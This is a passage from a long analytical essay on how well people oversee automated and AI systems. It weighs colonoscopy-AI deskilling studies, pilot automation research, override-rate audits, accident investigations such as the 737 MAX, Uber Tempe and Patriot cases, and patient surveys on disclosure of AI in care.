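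Another problem is that the inexperienced group's last phase came about 17 months after the first, on average. Junior doctors may improve over such a period, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the tool. Their patients in the last phase were also older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make polyps more common. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for these patient differences, the change from the first phase to the last was close to zero.

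### Can both results be right?

Experienced doctors took part in both studies, so their results are the fairest comparison. The table shows how the doctors' odds of finding something changed from before they had used AI to when they later worked without it.

| Doctors | What they had to find | Tool at the time of the later measurement | Change in odds (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
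| Poland, 19 experienced | An adenoma of any size | On for some days, off for others | −31% (−47% to −11%) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | A polyp of 5 mm or more | Removed | −7% (−24% to +12%) |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | A polyp of 5 mm or more | Removed | +3% (−21% to +34%) |

The intervals for the experienced doctors overlap, and a 20% fall in the odds would fit both. For a doctor who starts at 28%, that would be a drop to about 24%. The Norwegian trial therefore suggests that a fall as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely for its own doctors, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

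The choice of outcome may matter more than the statistics. An endoscopist who stopped noticing the smallest adenomas would do worse on the Polish measure but no worse on the Norwegian one, which excludes polyps under 5 mm. Missing only the smallest adenomas would also fit the steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland. The Norwegian measure relies on endoscopists estimating polyp size by eye, so one who tends to record 4 mm polyps as 5 mm will appear to find more.

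Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that their doctors had stopped using the tool altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that deskilling may fade once the tool is gone. An eye-tracking study that both teams cite found that endoscopists' eyes travelled less when AI was on. An endoscopist who has learned to wait for the AI to draw a box might keep waiting on a day without it, then lose the habit after a few weeks. That would be a lapse of vigilance more than a loss of skill. It would still endanger patients whenever the software went down for a day, but the risk would be smaller at a clinic that stopped using the tool permanently.

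A Japanese study counts against this explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a centre that installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms for three years, so its doctors also had the tool only part of the time. Their detection rates without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high rates kept improving. The study was larger than the Polish one, with 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). But it covered one centre and did not randomise patients, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for reasons unrelated to AI.

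A letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the Japanese data, doctors found more large adenomas, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, in the rooms without AI. It suggests that the tool distracts doctors with trivial growths. I find it hard to believe that a box around a tiny polyp makes an experienced doctor miss that many invasive cancers, which are often conspicuous.

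 Patients who differed between the rooms in ways that the matching missed would be a simpler explanation.

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of detection methods, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. Sánchez calls the Polish result a "signal", meaning a finding from a single study or from a design open to other explanations. Both descriptions are fair, but some press coverage has been more confident. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, presents the Polish study as showing how quickly AI can erode human abilities, which is more than a before-and-after comparison can establish.

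### What would settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. But if AI causes a lasting loss of skill, doctors who start with it will carry that loss into their period without it. A better design would randomly assign doctors to receive the tool now or a year later, so that researchers could compare the skills of doctors using it with those of doctors who have not yet been exposed to it, over the same months.

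Researchers would test every doctor without AI before the tool arrived, at intervals while it was in use, and again one month and six months after its removal. This would distinguish a habit that fades quickly from a lost skill. On test days, a second endoscopist who did not know the doctor's group could re-examine the same patients and count what the doctor missed, so differences between patients would matter much less. They would also record inspection times and workload, and report large and small growths separately.

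Such a trial would need about 3,400 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 25%, and more once the analysis accounts for similarities among each doctor's procedures. Adding doctors would help more than adding procedures, because six or seven doctors in a group are too few to average out individual differences.

The trial could also test a remedy proposed by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) in a letter with the same title as the Polish study. They argue that doctors who use AI may be shifting their attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel, and that this is harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

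The audits are a good idea, but the Polish study gives reason to doubt that unaided practice preserves skill. Its doctors did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI, far more unaided practice than any hospital is likely to schedule. If the fall in detection was real deskilling, that practice did not prevent it. Practice might work better if doctors found out afterwards what they had missed, as they would in a simulator. A trial could compare practice with and without this feedback.

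### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots have used automation for much longer than endoscopists have. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates that it is in use for 90% of flight time, so on a two-hour flight, two pilots share about 12 minutes of manual flying.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied how cockpit automation affects manual flying. They had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. According to Flight Safety Foundation, they recorded how often the pilots strayed significantly from the correct speed, altitude or course. The pilots' physical control of the aircraft held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's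 position without a map display. According to slides on the study published by NASA, well-learned hand-eye skills last without regular practice, but the ability to recall procedures and reason through the next steps does not.

This result qualifies Bainbridge's argument, which predicted that physical skills would fade too. It is worrying for people who oversee AI, because their work is mostly the kind of thinking that faded. However, the experiment had no record of how well the same pilots had performed years earlier. Some of the cognitive tasks may be harder even for pilots in full practice.

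Gan and Gan summarise two other studies that suggest hand-eye skills also need upkeep. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' manual handling in a simulator was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in the study of 126 pilots mentioned under licensing rules, also linked better manual flying to recent practice. Their test, a manual precision approach, demands fine control, so it may reveal a small decline that a count of significant deviations would miss. Neither result proves that practice preserves skill, since pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often.

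Airline records could have helped to answer that question, but the FAA could not easily tell how often pilots flew by hand. As a result, nobody knew whether its advice to do so more often had changed anything, or whether pilots at airlines that followed it had kept more of their skill. The audit that exposed this gap in the data, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), drew on interviews with managers at nine of 81 airlines, according to Avionics Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016).

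Hospitals can easily make the same mistake. Software that records when an AI tool is on could also count each doctor's unaided cases with almost no extra work, but someone has to decide to start counting before the doctors' skill is in doubt.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The Polish endoscopists learned to search a bowel long before they had AI. A trainee who starts with the tool switched on may never learn to do it as well. An expert who is out of practice can refresh the skill, but someone who never had it needs to be taught from the beginning. A before-and-after study cannot detect a trainee's failure to learn, because there is no earlier performance to compare with.

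Lenharo's article describes accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that did not use AI. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

The other example is a randomised trial by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They asked 52 software engineers to complete a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, the engineers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those with AI did especially badly on questions where they had to diagnose errors in code.

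Random assignment makes this trial stronger evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy studies, but it tested how well engineers learned something new rather than whether they lost existing skills. The engineers also did only one task and took a quiz right afterwards, so the trial can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of similar work.

The finding carries over best to people who are learning something new, including experienced staff. A reactor operator who moves to a different control system, or a radiologist who starts using a new kind of scanner, is a learner again for a while. The weakness in diagnosing errors is worrying because overseers have to do exactly that. But trainees in medicine and aviation learn under supervision and must pass exams, which should catch some of what they failed to learn. A quiz is also a poor test of how well someone would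 treat a patient. An engineer who can't explain an error on paper might still find it by running the code, whereas a doctor often has no second chance to catch a mistake.

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors fit the same pattern. They found more polyps with the tool, but after it was removed, the four who carried on found about as many as they had before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last. The doctors seem to have relied on the tool without learning from it, but the study had no comparison group of junior doctors training without AI over the same period, so we don't know how much they would have learned without it.

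According to the trial tracker Syfrah (2026), researchers in Larissa, Greece, are randomly assigning 10 trainees to learn colonoscopy with or without AI, and the groups will later swap. The researchers will compare the adenomas each trainee finds with those found by a supervising expert, which is a much better measure than detection alone. They expect to finish in 2027. With only 10 trainees, one or two who are unusually gifted could skew the results.

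### What override rates can and cannot show

A hospital that can't run a trial may instead check its logs to see how often staff override the AI. The right rate depends on how often the tool is wrong, so the override rate alone can't show whether staff are neglecting the tool or trusting it blindly.

Two hypothetical wards use the same sepsis alarm. Each receives 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are true, and each dismisses 900. The nurses on one ward check every patient and dismiss only false alerts, while the nurses on the other are overwhelmed and dismiss alerts at random.

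| Ward | Override rate | True alerts dismissed | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 0 of 100 | 100% |
| Random | 90% | 90 of 100 | 90% |

The override rates are identical. Asking experts to review the overrides is of limited help, because they would judge 90% of the random ward's overrides to be right. Most of the alerts were false, so even dismissing them at random was usually correct. Real figures can overstate skill just as much. In the English study of Google's mammography tool, specialists avoided about 42 needless recalls for each cancer they dismissed, so by that count about 98% of their overrides were right.

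Low override rates are just as ambiguous. If staff accept 99% of an AI's recommendations, the AI may be excellent or the staff may have stopped checking. Override rates also don't measure omission errors, because staff can't override an alert that was never raised. One example is the widely used sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases. Sánchez reports that, given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model rated the first as more at risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Doctors who often dismissed its alerts could have been exercising good judgement, but even a complete record of their overrides would have left out most of the sepsis cases.

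Fatigue can change how people respond over a single day. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* reports on 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. With AI, endoscopists found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three procedures of the day but only 39.9% of later ones, while without AI the rate stayed at about 40% all day. The researchers suspected that repeated alerts had tired the doctors. This is plausible, although doctors who do many procedures a day may also differ from those who do few. An average override rate for the whole day would hide such a change.

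A useful audit would sample accepted alerts as well as dismissed ones. On the careful ward, every accepted alert is true and every dismissed one is false. On the random ward, 10% of alerts are true in both groups, which would show that the nurses are not distinguishing true alerts from false ones. The hospital should also sample patients who never triggered an alert, to find cases that both the tool and the staff missed.

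It is hard to judge afterwards whether an alert was true. If a nurse responds and the patient gets antibiotics in time, sepsis may never develop, and the alert will look false. Reviewers who know the outcome will also find the right decision more obvious than it was at the time. They should therefore first judge each case from the record as it stood when the alert sounded, without seeing what the nurse decided. They can then use the nurse's stated reason to tell whether the nurse dismissed the alert because of information the software lacked, such as a blood test that had just come back normal, or only because the night was busy.

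## Accident investigations

After a fatal accident, investigators may spend a year reconstructing a few minutes of one operator's work. They can often establish what the operator had practised and been told about the system, and how much time and authority the operator had to intervene. Some also say who was responsible. Experiments rarely provide this much detail about people in real danger, but the best-documented accidents involve older and simpler software than today's AI.

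### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months: Lion Air flight 610 in the Java Sea in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes show the danger of relying on people to correct a system that nobody has told them about. They can't show how machine learning fails, because the system behind both crashes, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional automation. It followed fixed rules, learned nothing from data and moved the controls itself instead of advising the pilots.

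The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack. If the angle became too steep in manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the adjustable horizontal surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, investigated the Lion Air crash, and KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) describes how this went wrong:

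1. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. It was using the left one, a replacement that read about 21° too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it.
2. Once the pilots had retracted the flaps, MCAS responded to the false reading by moving the stabiliser to push the nose down for ten seconds.
3. The pilots used switches on their control wheels to move the stabiliser back. This also reset MCAS.
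4. Five seconds later MCAS, which was still receiving the false reading, pushed the nose down again.
5. Whenever the pilots undid less than MCAS had done, the remaining error carried over to the next round.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes of the flight. The captain kept the aircraft under control by repeatedly moving the stabiliser back, then handed over to the first officer, who moved it back too little. Holding the nose up eventually took 103 pounds of force on the control column, more than the 75 pounds US rules allow. All 189 people on board died.

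Boeing made each MCAS activation more dangerous when, after flight tests, it raised the limit on stabiliser movement from 0.6° to 2.5°. The stabiliser could move only 4.2° in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the end of its travel. It moved at 0.27° per second, so a full 2.5° took just over nine seconds.

### Why pilots had not heard of MCAS

In March 2016 Boeing proposed removing MCAS from the pilots' manual and from the list of differences between the MAX and earlier 737s. The FAA agreed, but nobody recorded the reasoning in the minutes. Boeing argued that MCAS worked automatically in the background, that pilots would not encounter it in normal flight, and that they already had a procedure for a stabiliser that moved on its own. US regulations also tell manufacturers to leave out of the manual information that is not directly related to airworthiness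 or that concerns things the crew cannot control.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down the differences. It wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would not need simulator training, and MCAS helped achieve that.

The existing procedure is the most serious of Boeing's reasons. Pilots can't learn about every component, and two cutout switches would have stopped MCAS whatever triggered it. But pilots had to recognise that the procedure applied. It was for a "runaway" stabiliser, which moves continuously, whereas MCAS stopped after a few seconds or when pilots used their trim switches, then waited before starting again. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted automatic nose-down movement. Boeing had disabled that feature while MCAS was operating, so experience of the older aircraft could mislead pilots.

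The false reading also set off other warnings. The captain's control column vibrated continuously to warn of a stall, and messages showed that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. An alert for differing angle-of-attack readings would have pointed to the cause, but Boeing had not enabled it correctly.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before. They did not know about MCAS either, but an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat noticed that the aircraft was diving. After 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations, the captain used the cutout switches. He then flew on to Jakarta, with the stall warning active for about 96 minutes in all.

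KNKT concludes that knowing about MCAS would have improved the next crew's chances. This is plausible, but other information mattered too. The captain of the earlier flight had discussed the replacement sensor with an engineer before take-off, which helped him identify the problem. After landing, he reported the disagreeing instruments but left the continuous stall warning and the use of the cutout switches out of the maintenance log. The next crew therefore lacked information from Boeing about the design and from the previous captain about that aircraft.

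### Three seconds to react

Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so it did not have to do the more rigorous analyses that might have revealed the danger of depending on a single sensor. The classification assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds and then move the stabiliser back until they no longer had to pull on the column.

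The Lion Air captain pulled back on the control column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, faster than Boeing had assumed, but he did not use the stabiliser switches until MCAS had finished its ten-second movement. The crew on the previous flight also pulled back within two or three seconds, but took 220 seconds to work out what was wrong. An operator can respond to a symptom almost instantly and still need several minutes to find its cause, so a fast reaction in a test is weak evidence that an overseer can deal with the fault.

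Boeing used pilots in a simulator to assess the hazard. The tests made the stabiliser move but did not reproduce the sensor failure behind the movement, so the pilots did not face the accompanying alarms. KNKT adds that the tests did not cover the full 2.5° of movement or repeated activations. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they expected pilots to correct each one in turn.

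KNKT also notes that the probability analysis for aircraft systems leaves out human error, even though manufacturers often count on the crew to contain a failure. In the break-even formula, Boeing in effect set *c*, the share of the system's errors that people correct, at 100%. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alarm that could accompany a failure, and that it develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots.

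### What changed after the first crash

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text included a description of the repeated nose-down movements that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause, and instructions for pilots to set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

Four months later, the Ethiopian Airlines pilots faced the same kind of fault. They discussed the switches and apparently used them. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data indicate that about half a minute before impact, the switches were no longer in the cutout position. MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

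The second crash is hard to explain by a lack of information alone, because the FAA had published the right procedure by then. A written procedure does not give pilots practice in carrying it out under heavy control forces with several alarms sounding. How well the procedure works can also depend on when they use it. According to preliminary findings that KNKT cites, the crew could not move the stabiliser by hand after using the switches.

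Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. Before pilots could fly it again, the FAA required them to complete simulator training that covered MCAS, training Boeing had tried to avoid. Boeing also changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading. The redesign probably matters more than the training because it leaves pilots with fewer failures to catch.

### Disagreement about responsibility

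KNKT lists nine contributing factors in chronological order, without ranking them or assigning blame. Most concern Boeing's assumptions and design, the repair shop, or maintenance and record-keeping. The last is that the crew had difficulty managing the aircraft and the checklists and communicating with each other, problems that instructors had already noticed during training.

The Ethiopian investigators gave a narrower probable cause, repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS due to a false sensor reading (quoted in AeroInside, *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*). The NTSB took the unusual step of publishing its own comments after Ethiopia left them out of the final report (NTSB, 2022). A month later, it added further objections and described the earlier comments as concerning the report's "insufficient attention" to human performance (NTSB, 2023).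 According to Flightradar24, the French investigation bureau also published separate comments.

Both sides had national interests at stake. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, and the NTSB represented the country that built and certified the aircraft. This is a reason to read their evidence as well as their conclusions, though it does not make either side wrong.

Political investigators were freer to assign blame. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The staff argued that the rules must be flawed if an aircraft that complied with them could crash twice. Two crashes from the same fault in less than five months are much harder to attribute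 to chance than one.

### The safety driver in Tempe

Unlike the MAX pilots, the driver of Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, had the job of watching the road while software drove and taking over if it made a mistake. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing.

The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash found that Uber's software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different times, and discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed. It was not designed to account for pedestrians outside crossings. The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before acting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The Volvo's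 own emergency braking was disabled, and the driver got only an audible warning, 0.2 seconds before impact.

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would probably still have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her more slowly. Rough arithmetic supports this. The car was travelling at about 20 metres a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 30 metres, and hard braking takes about another 30, so someone who saw Herzberg three seconds before impact, from about 60 metres away, would have had just enough room to stop.

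The NTSB found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said contributing factors included Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and lack of safeguards against complacency. Uber banned phones and had cameras inside its cars, but rarely checked the recordings. A few months before the crash, it had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, removing a colleague who might have noticed that the driver was not watching the road.

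Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber with a crime. The driver was charged with negligent homicide the following year, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and received three years' supervised probation. The outcome partly fits Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", because the only person convicted was the one with the least influence over the system's design. But she probably had enough time to brake, and she had accepted the job of backup driver.

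### Patriot crews and friendly aircraft

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The Patriot software identified objects partly by how they flew, and it misclassified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft therefore appeared to be attacking the battery.

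A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They were fully trained, but the training had focused on recognising general types of threat and included little about threats specific to Iraq or how to spot false alarms. It had also taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world.

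The crew had the authority to hold fire but had little independent evidence that they should. The battery's electronic request for identification got no reply, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about the surrounding airspace. The board thought that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. It attributed the deaths to several factors, including training, firing rules, identification equipment and airspace control.

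The Patriot crew had roughly ten times as long to react as the Uber driver, who could have seen the software's mistake by looking through the windscreen. But most of the crew's evidence came from the system they were supposed to check. A working link to someone who knew where the Tornado was would have helped them much more than being told to be more careful.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control, with suitable displays and training.

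The Defense Science Board also pointed out the many opportunities for error. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war, while Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false warnings, nearly a third of all missile warnings in this simplified example. Crews can therefore have good reason to doubt the warnings of a system that classifies almost every aircraft correctly.

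### AI in sinus surgery

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the software. The feature identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

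*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, examined reports to the FDA about the device. In the roughly three years it was on sale before the AI was added, the FDA received eight unconfirmed reports, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Over the following four years or so, it received at least 100, and at least 10 people were reportedly injured. Most of the injuries allegedly involved the system misinforming surgeons about the position of their instruments.

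That is about nine times as many reports a year, but it does not show that AI made the device less safe. Surgeons may have used it far more often in the later period, and the article does not give the number of operations in either period. The FDA warns that it sometimes receives several reports about one incident and that the reports cannot establish blame on their own. Publicity about injuries can also lead more people to report them.

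Two patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, sued after operations in Texas in 2022 and 2023. Each says an injury to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain, led to a stroke, and that the AI contributed. The same surgeon performed both operations. Acclarent paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees between 2014 and 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. The payments mean he was not an entirely independent judge of the product, though they do not show that he did anything wrong.

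| Statement | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TruDi's AI contributed to two strokes | Both lawsuits | Allegation, which Acclarent denies |
| Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it | Fernihough's lawsuit | Allegation; Reuters could not review the supporting material |
| The surgeon warned Acclarent about unresolved problems | Fernihough's lawsuit | Allegation; Reuters could not establish whether he did |
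| Some TruDi software displayed an instrument's tip in the wrong place | FDA recall record | Official record of a fault, with no mention of AI |

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system, its AI and any alleged injury. Acclarent said in court filings that it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Both lawsuits were continuing when Reuters published its findings in February 2026.

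FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) is the strongest evidence of a fault. The system could show a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong position, which risked damage to the skull base or a leak of the fluid around the brain. The FDA listed the cause as a "software design change", and Acclarent told customers to stop using the affected curettes with the system until they installed a corrected version.

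The recall does not prove the lawsuits' claims. It concerned a curette, whereas the plaintiffs had operations in which the surgeon used a balloon to widen a sinus opening. A design change could involve machine learning or an ordinary error in calculating an instrument's position.

None of these documents is an accident investigation. The public evidence does not establish how the surgeon had trained on the new features, what Acclarent had told him about their limits, or what the screen showed in the seconds before each injury. Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea" he was near the carotid artery, but a court order restricts access to those records. An independent investigator would need the system's logs, the scans and the exact software version, and would have to replay the operation with the AI feature turned off.

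An investigation can change the apparent cause of a reported failure, as it did with Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors. At least 16 reports claimed that the monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data. The company may be right, but it was assessing its own product and declined to explain fully what had happened in each incident. A display problem could also endanger a patient, since a doctor cannot act on a correct result that isn't displayed.

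The FDA has lost some of the staff who could check such explanations. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of the agency's main technical units were laid off or left in early 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services says the FDA still applies the same rigorous standards and continues to recruit experts.

### What accident reports cannot show

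A single accident can disprove an assumption, as Lion Air 610 did with the assumption that every trained crew would recognise an MCAS failure within seconds. But it can't show how often crews would fail, because investigators mainly study cases in which the human check did not work.

Suppose pilots at one airline face 1,000 dangerous faults and correct 990, while pilots at another face 1,000 and correct 900. If every uncorrected fault causes a crash, investigators will examine 10 crashes at the first airline and 100 at the second. The human check will have failed in every one of these crashes, even though pilots corrected 99% of the faults at the first airline and 90% at the second. To compare these success rates, someone would have to count the faults that pilots corrected.

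Those successes often leave little trace. The captain of the earlier Lion Air flight filed a report that did not describe the full problem, and the airline did not treat the flight as a serious incident before the aircraft took off again. Investigators studied his recovery closely only because the next crew died. Boeing did have a list of 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the stall warning had activated. The crew returned to the airport on 21 of them, diverted on three and continued on five, and the outcome of one is unknown. Such records are useful, but they include only the events that somebody reported.

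A failure rate estimated from a single accident is also very uncertain. KNKT assumed that the MAX fleet had flown 500,000 hours with two sensors on each aircraft, and estimated one sensor failure per million hours. The limit for a "hazardous" failure is one in ten million hours. But with one event, a 95% confidence interval runs from about one failure in 40 million hours to one in 180,000. Boeing's longer record for the 737, with 25 stall-warning activations in more than 240 million flight hours, implies a rate of about one in ten million, although these sensors did not cause all of the activations. The strongest objection to using a single sensor was therefore the damage its failure could do, not the estimated rate.

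Hindsight makes the right decision look easier than it was. Anyone who reads about Lion Air 610 already knows which warning mattered and which two switches would have helped. The pilots had to work that out while dealing with several alarms, a checklist and instructions from air traffic control. Investigators can reduce this bias by giving other crews the same alarms in a simulator without telling them the cause. If most of those crews also fail, the problem is unlikely to be one pilot's carelessness. If most succeed, the investigators still have to ask whether the crews were more alert because they knew they were in a test.

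Even a thorough report may not show which improvement would save the most lives. KNKT counts something as a contributing factor if its absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, but does not estimate by how much. An airline therefore cannot tell from the nine factors whether to spend extra money on simulator sessions, maintenance checks or better fault reporting. It could learn more by testing each change on crews who face the same failure, and by recording the faults its pilots catch in ordinary flights.

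## Surveys on disclosure and on challenging AI

Surveys can estimate how many patients want to know about AI in their care and how many staff feel able to disagree with it. Accident investigations can't, because they establish what individual pilots or drivers knew. But survey answers vary with the wording of the question, and people don't always act as they say they would. Most of the recent surveys are about medicine.

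### Being told and being asked

In June 2026, 72% of US adults said it was extremely or very important for health care providers to tell them if AI is being used in their care, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, a survey of 3,488 people. A larger share wanted to be told about uses that affect medical decisions than about uses for paperwork.

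The University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare* reports a November 2025 survey that distinguished wanting to be told from wanting to be asked.

| Use of AI | Should be told (Pew) | Want to give permission each time (Michigan) | Want notice only (Michigan) | Want neither (Michigan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis; Michigan's question also covered choosing treatments | 81% | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Taking notes | 72% | 46% | 38% | 16% |
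| Scheduling; Michigan's question also covered billing | 56% | 45% | 39% | 16% |

In the Michigan survey, 84% wanted at least to be told about AI in billing or scheduling, compared with 56% for scheduling in the Pew survey. The answer options probably explain much of the gap. Pew offered "yes", "no" and "not sure", while the Michigan team offered two answers for people who wanted to know and only one for people who didn't.

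In an older Michigan survey, the level of support for disclosure depends on which answers are counted. The survey covered 2,021 adults in mid-2023 and included a video about AI in health care, according to Psychiatric News (2024). MLO's *Should organizations alert people if AI is used in their healthcare?* reports that participants rated the statement that it was important to them to be told about AI in their care as not at all, somewhat, fairly or very true. About 63% chose "very true", which is the figure others usually quote, but only 4.8% chose "not at all true".

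It also takes no effort to tell a pollster that you want to give permission every time. Very few women opted out of AI in the NHS Grampian screening study, although people who would say no if asked may not bother to opt out. If a hospital let patients decide about every AI tool and expected half of them to do so, it would probably be overestimating.

### What makes AI more acceptable

*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) tested how much accuracy and a doctor's involvement matter to people when AI makes a diagnosis. In the study, 3,000 US adults chose between pairs of imaginary clinic visits in which an AI diagnosed a rash from a photograph. The researchers varied the other details at random to estimate how much each one changed people's choices.

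| Detail of the visit | Compared with | Increase in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 points |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 points |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 points |
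| AI trained on representative US data | No information about the data | 11.9 points |
| FDA approval | No approval | 11.1 points |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 points |

Participants valued a clinician's presence about as much as an improvement in the AI from worse than a general practitioner to equally good. They were not told that the clinician checked the diagnosis, so some may have wanted a person to talk to. Every visit involved AI, so the experiment can't show how many people would have refused AI altogether.

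*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) found similar priorities among 340 US patients, who compared labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Including information about any one of regulatory approval, high accuracy, a provider's oversight or the AI's advantage over usual care raised acceptance by 13 to 18%. Information on data privacy had less influence, although patients often name privacy as a major worry when surveyed about it. On privacy, the labels differed only in whether patients opted in to data sharing or had to opt out, so a label disclosing that data would be sold might have mattered more.

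The stakes have a less consistent effect on trust. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,185 US adults. Compared with recommendations about sepsis, respondents were more likely to trust those about lung and colon cancer and less likely to trust those about depression and heart failure. The heart failure recommendation was to go home from the emergency room, so people may have been reacting to what the doctor proposed as much as to how serious the illness was.

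### Does disclosure lower trust?

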